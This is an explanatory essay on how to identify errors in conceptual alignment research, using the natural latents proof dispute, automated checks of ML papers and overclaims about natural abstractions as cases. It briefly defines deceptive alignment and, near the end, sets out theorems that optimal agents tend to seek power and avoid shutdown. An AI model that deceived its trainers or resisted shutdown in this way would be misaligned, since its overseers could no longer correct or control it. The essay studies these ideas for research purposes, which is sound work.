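# What counts as an error in conceptual and pre-paradigmatic AI alignment writing

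## What is conceptual alignment research, and why is it hard to say when it is wrong?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as the people who build and use them intend, and the field that studies this problem. Much of the research concerns future systems more capable than their overseers, which researchers cannot yet test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that developers today measure relatively surface-level properties, and that many of the questions that might decide whether to deploy a future model remain "vague or ill-defined".

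Writing on alignment takes several forms. Some papers contain proofs. Others report experiments, such as one showing that training a language model to write insecure code can make it misaligned. Some writing argues in prose, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in 2014 in an early case for worrying about the alignment problem. Much of the field's thinking also appears in posts on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A single post may combine a little mathematics, a summary of an experiment, an analogy and a forecast, and draw a conclusion that depends on all of them. To find out whether such a post is wrong, a reader has to check each part in a different way, and for some parts it is unclear how to do that.

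### Research that people can only argue about

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some domains, they check whether a number improves, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which for him includes mathematics, they ask looser questions (was this a good experiment, does the hypothesis fit the data, is the proof correct), but experiments and formal methods keep their answers from diverging too far. In conceptual research, none of these methods helps much, so evaluators have to rely on thinking and arguing. In Carlsmith's words, "you come to a view, and … that's it". His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. Within alignment, examples include threat models, overall strategies and critiques of proposals that nobody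 can test yet.

The definition classifies work by the tools available for checking it, regardless of the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the category because physicists could evaluate it with predictions and mathematics. Work that uses equations can still fall within the category. Carlsmith counts several attempts to formalize agency as conceptual research, presumably because a proof can show that a theorem follows from a definition of agency, but not that the definition captures what people mean by "agent".

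Whether work counts as conceptual also depends on when someone has to judge it. A forecast about the world in 2040 will turn out right or wrong, but people need to judge it before they can check. Work can also stop being conceptual. Some ideas about deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training while pursuing other aims) began as pure argument, and researchers became able to test them as models improved. Conceptual alignment research is therefore alignment work that people judge mainly by argument, because neither experiments nor formal proof can settle it at the time.

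Carlsmith thinks humanity has a weak record of judging this kind of work, and points to how long disagreements last in philosophy, ethics and politics. But analytic philosophers often agree fairly well on which papers are good and which objections are forceful, even when they disagree about the answers. If alignment researchers are similar, two reviewers could agree that an argument fails and still disagree about whether its conclusion is true. Carlsmith sees even this much disagreement as a reason for pessimism.

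In the discussion under the essay, one reader objected that the same kind of conceptual work is found throughout normal science. The reader had found two very different figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling molecules, one near a millisecond and the other near ten. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both. The reader thought one team had probably not measured what it thought it was measuring, because of an unstated assumption. Carlsmith replied that the reader was confusing how people come up with a claim with how they check it. Once somebody proposes the hidden assumption, an experiment can probably test it.

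The reader was not satisfied, because checking a finished claim differs from evaluating research in progress. Suppose an author asks a reviewer, human or machine, whether a draft is missing a key idea. If the reviewer names one, other people can usually confirm that it is missing, but nobody can confirm an answer that the draft looks good. Carlsmith did not see why this should make alignment worse off than other fields that need good suggestions from their researchers, and that seems fair. The definition still separates claims that a test can settle from claims that it cannot. But the asymmetry exists in every field, and it means that a list of confirmed errors does not show how many remain.

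Another reader preferred to replace the categories with a single scale from easy to hard to verify. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but defended the categories as an explanation of what makes verification easy.

### Is alignment "pre-paradigmatic"?

Researchers often call alignment pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science* (1962), a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used "paradigm" for a concrete achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that is impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. People who learned their field from the same achievement seldom disagree about the field's fundamentals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* explains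 that the paradigm also gives them the standard for judging proposed solutions.

People who studied light before Newton had no such standard. Some took light to be particles coming from bodies, others a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others explained it partly by an emanation from the eye. Each writer rebuilt the subject from its foundations, chose supporting observations fairly freely, and responded to rival schools as much as to nature. Kuhn still called them scientists and credited them with significant contributions.

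An example about electricity from the same chapter shows why mistakes are hard to identify without a paradigm. Almost none of the early descriptions of electrical effects mention that chaff, after flying to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again. The bounce seemed mechanical, so observers left it out. Later researchers recognized repulsion as an electrical effect. A reviewer of the early descriptions would have had little reason to call the omission an error, since the field did not yet share a theory that treated the bounce as electrical. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon on the general point: "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion."

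The word has a similar meaning in alignment. Dovetail's short definition, *Pre-paradigmatic*, explains that the field has a generally agreed cluster of problems but no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. For this reason, Dovetail describes many of its own projects as finding definitions or removing confusion.

Researchers disagree about whether the label "pre-paradigmatic" fits at least one part of the field, mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internals of neural networks to work out what computations they perform. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argued that this area has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with artificial networks. Its researchers adopted the ideas that networks represent things and that many neurons can share in one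 representation. They disable parts of a network to see what changes, much as neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain. They also inherited a standard of success. Neuroscientists had reported a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported one that responds to Donald Trump. Sharkey found the inherited paradigm unsatisfactory, because computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress, but still counted it as a paradigm.

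Several commenters objected. One thought some of the parallels were superficial, since switching off a component to see what happens is about the most basic experiment in any science. Adam Shai suspected that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" really mean that the area has no good paradigm at present, and asked whether the disagreement was only about semantics. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what other word could express that researchers have no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. One suggestion was to say that the area lacks good paradigms, as Daniel Tan (2024) had in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*. TsviBT still wanted a proper term, so that people could treat such fields as a class and ask how to work in them.

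Sharkey conceded that the verdict depends on whether one places the area within neuroscience or machine learning, and that, seen from machine learning, it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic". Sharkey was also unsure whether the answer should change what anyone does. The participants therefore nearly agreed on the facts, and disagreed partly about the meaning of a word and partly about which field to view the area from. Sharkey's argument also covers the most experimental part of alignment. It gives no reason to think that people who write about threat models or the nature of agency share concepts, methods and standards of success, and "pre-paradigmatic" describes a field that lacks these.

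### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and counting errors

A field without a paradigm can still contain many questions with undisputed answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows the alignment researcher Jan Leike in distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, which helps to identify those questions. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, so that reasonable experts may differ, as when they decide what a research paper implies. Crisp and fuzzy are the ends of a spectrum. People can still be reliable at fuzzy tasks. For example, hardly anyone can state exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people easily recognize one. The difficult cases are those where people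 lack clear criteria and also have poor judgement.

Most pieces of alignment research involve both sorts of task. An experimenter who runs a correct program has still decided what to measure, which results to plot and what they mean for more capable systems. A reviewer can confirm that the program is correct without confirming that any of those decisions were sound.

Crisp tasks have what statisticians and machine learning researchers call ground truth, an answer that is accepted independently of the reviewers and can be used to score their verdicts. Suppose a manuscript contains ten errors, and everyone agrees on what they are. A reviewer flags eight passages, of which six are errors on the list and two are fine.

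| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error-catching rate, or recall | Errors found, as a share of all errors present | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Precision | Real errors, as a share of everything flagged | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| False alarms | Flagged items that are not errors | 2 |

Neither percentage means much alone. If the manuscript has a hundred sentences and each of the ten errors is in a different sentence, a reviewer who flags every sentence achieves 100% recall but only 10% precision. Recall also takes more knowledge to compute than precision, because someone has to know about the four errors the reviewer missed as well as judge the eight flagged passages. A reviewer's "it looks good" doesn't reveal those missed errors. One way around this is to plant the errors, so that whoever planted them knows the full list.

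### Four kinds of flaw

All of this takes for granted that people can say what an error is. In conceptual writing the word covers at least four different things, and a short invented argument can contain all of them:

> We trained a model to be honest and then asked it 200 questions. It gave false answers to 12 of them, so it was honest 96% of the time. This kind of training therefore makes models honest, however capable they become. An honest model hides nothing from its overseers, so they will always know what it is planning. Alignment is simply the problem of knowing what our systems are planning, and this method solves it.

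The percentage is wrong, because 12 false answers out of 200 is 6%, which leaves 94%. This is a checkable error, meaning a flaw that a competent person from any school of thought can confirm by a known procedure, in this case by redoing the division. People can learn little about how much a flaw matters from how easy it is to check. This one is the least important flaw in the passage, since correcting the figure would leave the rest of the argument as strong or weak as before.

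The sentence beginning "Training of this kind" contains an overclaim, which is a conclusion stated more strongly or broadly than the support given for it allows. The author tested one model on 200 questions and drew a conclusion about every model at every level of capability. Few readers would defend that conclusion. But if the author had tested five models of increasing size and claimed only that the result would hold for the next size up, competent reviewers could disagree about whether the claim went beyond the evidence, and no calculation could settle the disagreement.

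Next, the word "honest" changes its meaning. In the test it meant that the model answered questions truthfully, but two sentences later it means that the model conceals nothing. A model could answer every question truthfully and still conceal a plan that nobody asked about. This is equivocation, the use of one word in two senses in an argument that works only if the sense stays the same. A critic can expose it by replacing the word with each of its meanings in turn and checking whether the step still follows. The author could reply that "honest" meant "conceals nothing" from the start. That keeps the meaning steady, but then the 200 questions did not measure honesty in that sense, and the flaw becomes an overclaim about the test. Two careful reviewers could therefore classify the same flaw differently.

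The last sentence, by contrast, rests on a contested framing, a choice of concepts, assumptions or standards that informed researchers reject without being able to show it false. Many alignment researchers would say that alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, so a system that openly announces a harmful plan is misaligned, however well its overseers understand it. The author could answer that overseers who know about a plan can stop it, and that safety requires nothing more. They might then argue about whether overseers really could stop it, and evidence may one day bear on that, but neither side would have to give up its idea of what alignment is, whatever the evidence showed.

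Suppose a reviewer flags the percentage, the leap to all future models and the shift in the meaning of "honest", but not the framing in the final sentence. The reviewer's recall is 75% if the framing counts as an error and 100% if it doesn't. A reviewer who flags all four passages has a precision of 100% in the first case and 75% in the second.

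## Which errors can anyone check?

The wrong percentage in the invented argument about honesty takes seconds to check. Other checkable errors can take far more work, but there is still a procedure that the author and the critic both accept before they know the result. Mathematics, computer code and reported figures all have such procedures.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) set out to count objective mistakes in published machine learning papers. They call a mistake objective if it has "a clear right-or-wrong answer". Their examples are wrong calculations, incorrect formulas, logical contradictions, factual inaccuracies, and claims that don't match the reported results. They left out judgements about novelty, importance, clarity and writing quality, along with grammar and ordinary typos. They also told their checking software, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, not to comment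 on experimental design. Their definition therefore covers a miscalculated honesty score but not a poor choice of honesty test.

### Broken proofs and counterexamples

A critic can show that a step in a theorem's proof does not follow, which leaves open whether the theorem is true. A critic can also show that the theorem is false by finding a counterexample, a case that meets all of the theorem's conditions but not its conclusion. One example that Bianchi and colleagues describe involves both.

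It comes from a 2021 conference paper on graph neural networks. These networks take in a graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by arrows, in which each node has some numbers called features. Each layer computes new features for a node from its old features and those of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. A final function, R, then pools the features from all the layers at the terminal nodes, those with no outgoing arrows, into a single representation of the graph.

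An injective function never gives the same output for two different inputs. The paper's theorem was that if R and the functions in each layer are injective, then the whole network is too, so different graphs always get different representations. The checker flagged the proof's inference that two graphs with the same representation must have the same terminal nodes with the same features in every layer. R receives the features as an unordered pool, so equal outputs show only that the pools were equal, not which node or layer each number came from.

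A human reviewer then built a counterexample. It uses two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes, so every node is terminal and has no parents. The nodes have features 0 and 2 in one graph, and 1 and 3 in the other. The network has a single layer, which swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. No two inputs share an output, so the layer is injective.

| | Features before the layer | Features after the layer | Pool that R receives |
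|---|---|---|---|
| First graph | 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Second graph | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The graphs differ but the pools are identical, so R has to give both graphs the same representation, and the theorem is false.

A defender of the theorem could still reply that no real network would swap numbers in this way, or that attaching a layer label to each number before pooling would tell the two graphs apart. Both replies may be reasonable, but they apply to a different theorem, with an extra condition or a different network. The defence is stronger when the critic has misread the paper. The checker once objected that a quantity called Z was not a vector of probabilities, but the paper had explicitly defined it as one, so anyone who looked up the definition could see that the objection was mistaken.

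### The natural latents proof

A similar dispute in alignment theory, with harder mathematics, concerns natural latents, which are hidden variables that summarize what different parts of the world have in common. The researchers who study them hope that different minds, human or artificial, will settle on the same ones. A reader of one of their posts gave the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know the state of either the mirror or your skin, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the other.

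On 21 August 2025, johnswentworth (John Wentworth) and Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which contained what they took to be a proof about such variables. The proof concerns two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden one, Λ. It assumes that X₁ adds almost nothing about Λ for someone who knows X₂, and vice versa. It then replaces Λ with a new variable, Λ′, whose value is found by looking only at X₂ and drawing at random from the values of Λ that go with it, in their correct proportions. In the bathroom, this means looking at the mirror and drawing a temperature from those at which the mirror looks that way.

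Λ′ is drawn using only X₂, so someone who knows X₂ now learns nothing more about Λ′ from X₁. The theorem was about the other condition, that someone who knows X₁ learns almost nothing more about Λ′ from X₂. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that this condition still holds approximately, with an error at most nine times the larger of the two original errors.

They measured these errors with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of expressing how badly one probability distribution, Q, stands in for another, P:

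D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

If a coin is fair and someone models it as landing heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the coin really does land heads 90% of the time and the model treats it as fair, the divergence is about 0.37, so the order matters. The divergence is zero when the distributions match, and it can become very large when Q gives almost no probability to something that happens fairly often under P. In this notation, the theorem was that

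if D(P[X₁,X₂,Λ] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ|X₂]) ≤ ε
and D(P[X₁,X₂,Λ] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ|X₁]) ≤ ε,
then D(P[X₁,X₂,Λ′] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ′|X₁]) ≤ 9ε,

provided that every combination of values has some positive probability. The proof had three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and otherwise takes a fixed value that carries no information. Every error shrinks by the factor p, so the ratios between the errors stay the same, and it is enough to prove the theorem for very small errors.
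2. When errors are very small, replace the KL divergence with 2Σ(√P − √Q)², which is nearly equal to it and behaves like the square of an ordinary distance.
3. Get from P[Λ|X₂] to P[Λ′|X₁] in three stages, each of length at most √(ε/2). The total distance is then at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring this and doubling it gives 9ε.

Jeremy Gillen soon commented that the shrinking step "feels like magic" and that he was "kinda suspicious" of it, though everything else made sense to him. Wentworth replied by explaining how the two authors had thought of it. Gillen had not yet reported an error, since nobody can confirm or refute a suspicion. The algebra of the shrinking step was correct.

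Gillen and Alfred Harwood then worked through the proof as part of a research project. In October, in the discussion under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, they reported a counterexample in which the new error was more than 10 times the larger of the old ones. They traced the problem to the first two steps. The approximation in step 2 is accurate only if the ratio of P to Q is close to 1, but the shrinking in step 1 reduces the difference between them without changing their ratio. If P gives an outcome a probability of 0.4 and Q gives it 0.1, the first is still four times the second after both are divided by a million. The approximation is then about a fifth too low, however far the shrinking goes. At a ratio of a million to one, the true divergence is more than six times the approximation.

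Wentworth and Lorell set aside a day to check the report and posted updates as they went. They first raised a possible defence, that the troublesome part might vanish because each term in the approximation is multiplied by P, which also shrinks. After examining the code and the mathematics, they wrote that they were more convinced the problem was real. They also strengthened the counterexample. With one of its parameters set to 20 million, the ratio is in the millions, and it keeps growing in proportion to that parameter, so no larger constant could replace the 9.

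A simpler case shows how this happens, and a reader can check it with a calculator. Two lights are both on half the time and both off the other half, except that one time in a million the second light is on while the first is off. An alarm sounds 1% of the time when the first light is on, and never when it is off. Someone who can see the first light learns nothing more about the alarm from the second. Seeing only the second light loses very little information about the alarm, with a KL error of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁸.

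Now replace the alarm with one that depends on the second light alone, sounding 1% of the time when that light is on. Someone who sees only that the first light is off should expect the new alarm about twice in a hundred million occasions. But on the rare occasions when the lights disagree, it sounds 1% of the time, and the KL divergence penalizes such a surprise heavily. The error is now about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is 13 times the old one. If the lights disagree only once in a trillion occasions, the ratio rises to about 27, and it has no upper limit. (Replacing "never" with a minute probability, as the theorem requires, hardly changes these figures.)

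On 31 October, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a similar theorem with a different measure of error. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their average, M, instead of directly with each other:

JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M always gives an outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so no single unlikely outcome can make the divergence enormous. In the example with the lights, the new alarm's error on this measure is only about twice the old one's. Lorell's theorem also covers a third condition, that X₁ and X₂ are nearly independent once Λ is known. According to the theorem, none of the three errors after resampling exceeds five times the sum of the three original errors.

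This repair replaced the original theorem, which is still false, with a different one. Lorell was unsure whether the change of measure was a problem. In the comments, one reader defended the KL divergence as the principled choice for this research, because it measures how much worse predictions of the world are when they use the wrong distribution. Both theorems are about errors in a summary of the world, and no calculation can show which definition of "error" is right.

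The mistake affected more than one theorem. On 22 August 2025, a day after the flawed proof appeared, Wentworth and Lorell relied on that theorem in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". A stochastic natural latent may keep some randomness even after you have seen everything observable, as the exact temperature does in the bathroom. A deterministic one is almost fixed by what you can observe, like "cold enough to fog the mirror". They had spent most of four months trying to prove that whenever the stochastic kind exists, so does the deterministic kind, and they expected the result to support nearly all their later work. Their September paper, *Natural Latents*, relied on it too. Both posts now carry notices that the proof failed. While checking the counterexample, they estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal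 to a large part of their theory.

Harwood and Gillen (2026) still believed the larger theorem. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they reported that they had failed to prove it, but that long computer searches had found no counterexample. In the worst case they trusted, the best deterministic latent had about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one.

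They were right. In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell published a proof of the larger theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It showed that the ratio never exceeds 1,771, and people working with AI models have since lowered that figure to 96. The 2025 mistake therefore invalidated a proof, and the theorem about resampling was false, but the conclusion the authors cared about most was true.

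Any competent person could have confirmed the mistake once it was found, but finding it was slow. The proof stood for nearly two months, and Harwood and Gillen needed about 20 hours to find the flaw and several more days to be sure of it.

### Bugs in code and misreported results

A critic can check code by running it on a case with a known answer, running it again at higher precision, or writing a second program and comparing the outputs. The usual defence is that the fault is real but does not affect the result.

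The natural latents dispute depended partly on this defence. Before publishing, Wentworth and Lorell had searched by computer for counterexamples to the theorem and found some. Like the one Gillen and Harwood later reported, these put nearly all the probability on a single outcome. Computers round very small numbers, and Wentworth and Lorell assumed that rounding had produced these cases. Gillen and Harwood had already gone through the proof and felt confident of every step, and one of them also blamed rounding at first and spent a full day looking for the fault in the code.

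To rule out rounding errors, Gillen and Harwood switched to SymPy, a program that can calculate to as many digits as the user asks for. They later reported that SymPy lost precision without warning in some circumstances, which had made their KL figures substantially wrong a couple of times, and they moved to Mathematica. The theorem still fails despite the bug, because they had found a family of cases in which the ratio grows without limit. But the bug shows that rerunning a calculation in a more precise program is a reliable check only if that program works correctly.

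The same discussion contains a figure that looked misreported. Gillen and Harwood had given a ratio of more than 9.77 for one of their stronger examples, with the third condition included. One of the authors entered the same parameters and got about 3.4. Both figures were correct, but Gillen and Harwood had divided the new error by the largest of the old errors, while the author had divided it by their sum. If the two sides had been unable to ask each other what they had calculated, either could have accused the other of a mistake.

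A reader can check reported results by comparing the text with the tables, or the paper with the data it describes. Bianchi and colleagues found a robotics paper that gives 500 training steps for a procedure in the main text and 1,000 in a table. Anyone who reads the paper can confirm that the two figures can't both be right, but finding out which is wrong requires the authors' records, or at least a new run of the experiment. Another paper gives the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs and reports training on the first 15 million, but the dataset contains about 0.3 million. The correct size is known from outside the paper, but it is still unclear what the authors trained on.

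### Does the mistake matter?

Mistakes of this kind are common in the published literature. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two leading machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a leading journal, TMLR. One language model looked for mistakes, and a second re-examined each one to filter out false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Bianchi and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that some of the flags were wrong. The checker also misses mistakes.

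They sorted the flagged mistakes into four categories according to where each one appears:

| Category | Typical mistakes | Share of all flagged mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or formula | Wrong derivation, contradictory assumptions, typo in an equation | 54.0% |
| Text | Incorrect or logically imprecise explanation or definition | 31.4% |
| Table or figure | Wrong calculation, wrong caption, conflict with the text | 9.3% |
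| Cross-reference | Reference to the wrong equation, table or figure | 5.3% |

The categories group typos in equations with invalid proofs, so the counts measure how often papers contain mistakes but not how much harm the mistakes do. The authors therefore also asked whether each mistake was substantive, meaning that it could change some of the results, alter how people interpret the findings, or confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious. They took 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one substantive mistake and divided them among themselves. They confirmed that 263 mistakes were real, then judged which of those were substantive.

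| | Checker: substantive | Checker: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer: substantive | 62 | 24 | 86 |
| Human reviewer: minor | 14 | 163 | 177 |
| Total | 76 | 187 | 263 |

The checker and the human reviewers agreed on 225 of the 263 mistakes, or about 86%. Because both called most mistakes minor, they would have agreed on about 57% even if each had given out the same number of "substantive" labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance (about 28 percentage points) by the most that was possible (about 43 points). The result is about 0.66, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

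That is fairly good agreement, but it comes mostly from mistakes that both sides thought unimportant. Of the 100 mistakes that at least one side called substantive, both sides called only 62 substantive. The human reviewers had also already confirmed all the mistakes, which came from papers with proofs and tables and were judged against a written definition. The authors report that the human reviewers disagreed with one another too, but don't say how often, and they advise caution about the exact number of substantive mistakes.

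A paper on optimal control divided one probability distribution by another in a way that is invalid when the first puts all its weight on a single point, as it did there. The mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results, and both the checker and the human reviewer called it substantive. They disagreed about another paper, which claimed that the product of two covariance matrices (tables of how quantities vary together) must be positive semidefinite, a property that every covariance matrix has. The claim is false in general, but the checker called the mistake minor and the human reviewer called it substantive. Two mathematicians who agree that the claim is false could also disagree about how serious the mistake is, because that depends on how much of the paper they think relies on the claim.

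The natural latents mistake would be hard to classify for the same reason. In October 2025 it seemed that it might invalidate much of a research programme. By August 2026 the main theorem had a valid proof, and the main effect of the same flaw was lost time.

### Calculation, model and theory

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg distinguished three ways a scientific argument can fail: the calculation can contain a slip, the model can omit or misdescribe something important, or the theory behind the model can be wrong. They were concerned with arguments that some disaster, such as one caused by a particle accelerator, is extremely unlikely. Suppose an argument puts the probability at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments is unsound. The one-in-a-billion figure is then a poor guide to the risk, because nearly all the risk may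 come from the cases in which the argument is wrong. Rechecking the arithmetic addresses only the first kind of failure.

Nearly all the errors in this section so far have been failures of calculation, in a broad sense that includes proofs, code and copying numbers into tables. Failures of model can sometimes be checked too, when the model predicts something researchers can measure. In the invented argument about an honest AI, the author used the system's answers to 200 questions as a model of how it behaves in general. A critic could test that model by asking different questions or by offering the system a reward for lying. But nobody can run these tests on the much more capable systems that the conclusion also covers, because those systems do not exist yet.

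The flawed proof in the natural latents work was a calculation error. It is a modeling question whether the KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence better captures what it means for a summary to be nearly right. The work rests on the theory that different minds converge on the same hidden variables. If that is false, every theorem about natural latents could be correct and we could still learn little from them about AI systems. Researchers can gather some evidence by looking for such variables in real neural networks, but they would first have to agree on what counts as finding one.

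Even with the machine-checked proof of 2026, people still had to judge whether the formal statement expressed what the researchers had in mind. Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. One reader worried that the statement in Lorell's proof, which AI models had largely written, might not match the conjecture. Another contributor had already translated the conjecture into Lean independently, and adapted the proof to that version. This makes a mistranslation much less likely, though both versions could still reflect the same misunderstanding of what the original conjecture was for.

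## When does a claim go beyond its support?

Even a machine-checked theorem can come with an abstract that overstates it. A reader can look for an overclaim, a gap between what someone showed and what they said they had shown, in three steps:

1. Write down the result, with every assumption it needs.
2. Write down the conclusion in the author's own words, keeping words such as "proven", "will" and "most".
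3. List the premises that someone would have to add to get from the result to the conclusion, and look for support for each of them.

In the invented argument about the honest model, the author draws a conclusion about every future model from 200 questions. The conclusion follows only if the questions covered the situations in which a model might lie, other models trained in the same way would behave similarly, and greater capability would not change that behavior. The author supports none of these assumptions. The conclusion may still be true, but the author and the critic now know which premises they need to argue about.

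Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes four bad habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change to a system improved its performance, using mathematics to impress more than to clarify, and using words loosely or with misleading connotations. Presenting speculation as explanation is a plain overclaim. Mathematics can produce a less obvious one, because readers may assume that a theorem next to a claim supports it.

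### "Basically proven"

The work on natural latents is part of Wentworth's larger programme on what he calls natural abstractions, the summaries of the world that different minds are supposed to share. Some minds observing a rotating gear may track its speed and others its temperature, but none tracks the motion of each atom. In his many posts about this, Wentworth stated most of the definitions and proofs informally. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan wrote out formal proofs of two of his theorems and compared the theorems with the claims around them.

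The Telephone theorem concerns information that passes along a chain of systems, like a message in the game of telephone. As Wentworth summarized it, in the long run the chain either conserves a piece of information perfectly or loses it completely. It can conserve only information carried by quantities that are exactly equal in different parts of the chain.

Wentworth had also claimed that, for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can represent everything about it that matters far away. Assuming that his proofs held up, he wrote, this claim was "now basically proven", though he added that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Getting from the theorem to the claim takes at least three more premises:

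- The quantities that survive are few compared with the size of the system.
- What is true at an infinite distance is nearly true at ordinary distances.
- There is a right way to divide a physical system into the parts that make up the chain.

The first premise was that the summary has few dimensions. Jenner and colleagues found no support for this in the theorems, which did not address dimension. They doubted the second premise because the theorem covers only the infinite limit, while most of the summaries people care about apply at much shorter distances. For example, someone standing a few feet from a gear can see how fast it turns, but in another galaxy noise has drowned out that information.

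Their example against the third premise has two particles that are always on the same side of a line, so knowing where one is gives you some information about where the other is. But physicists can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then knowing one of these values gives you no information about the other. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, and that this strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. Jenner was tentatively sceptical, and they did not settle the question.

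Wentworth conceded the first point, writing that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time" and had made too strong a claim. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat exact constraints as more or less implying few dimensions, which he now thought was arguably untrue in general. He had therefore relied on the first premise without stating it. He also agreed about infinite distances, and said the finite case had turned out to be harder than he expected.

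The reviewers strongly agreed that the universe has good low-dimensional summaries, but thought people should believe this because of examples and experiments, not the theorems. An overclaim can therefore be true, and correcting it may change only the reasons for believing it.

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who shared Wentworth's hopes for such a theory, made a broader criticism. After questioning Wentworth throughout a journey of about 36 hours, he found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming whenever I look closely". His clearest example concerns Wentworth's argument that a market is a better model of intelligence than a single agent, because groups sometimes pass up certain gains. In the example, an alien offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The alien then offers a deal in which Alice gains $3 and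 Bob loses $1, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both deals, each would have been $2 better off.

Soares answered that a sufficiently capable Alice and Bob would take both deals and even things out between themselves. Wentworth's argument works only if they can't. This premise is much easier to notice in an example with two people and two offers than in a general statement about markets and agents. According to Soares, Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation.

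It is harder to say whether Wentworth oversold the programme as a whole. Another reader, who had asked him about his progress every month or two, did not feel misled and recalled him saying that he had nothing very robust in the mathematics yet. Soares had heard similar caveats and still thought that Wentworth had oversold his results. Wentworth said that his own estimate of how widely the mathematics applied had been at a peak when he and Soares talked. Both listeners may have reported accurately what they heard. An impression formed over many posts and conversations can't be checked against a theorem in the way that the words "basically proven" can. The charge of overselling is therefore much stronger when the critic quotes particular sentences, as Jenner and colleagues did.

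### Theorems about power

A long-standing worry about advanced AI, called instrumental convergence, is that power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all seek it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this idea.

The paper used Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are simple models of an agent and its environment. An MDP has a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

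Suppose an agent has to turn left or right. If it turns left, it is shut down permanently. If it turns right, it can choose to stay forever in state B or state C. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to shutdown, B and C. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so turning right is optimal in the other four. With a thousand alternatives to shutdown, shutdown would be best in only one in 1,001 arrangements.

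The general theorem covers every way of distributing a given set of rewards among the states. If the final options available after going right include a copy of those available after going left, going right is better in at least as many of these arrangements as going left. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

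Turner and colleagues also defined power, as the reward that an agent could obtain from a state if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest total reward available from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the agent can't influence. E is the average over reward functions, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent cares only about the long run, a state's power is 1/2 with one final option, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three.

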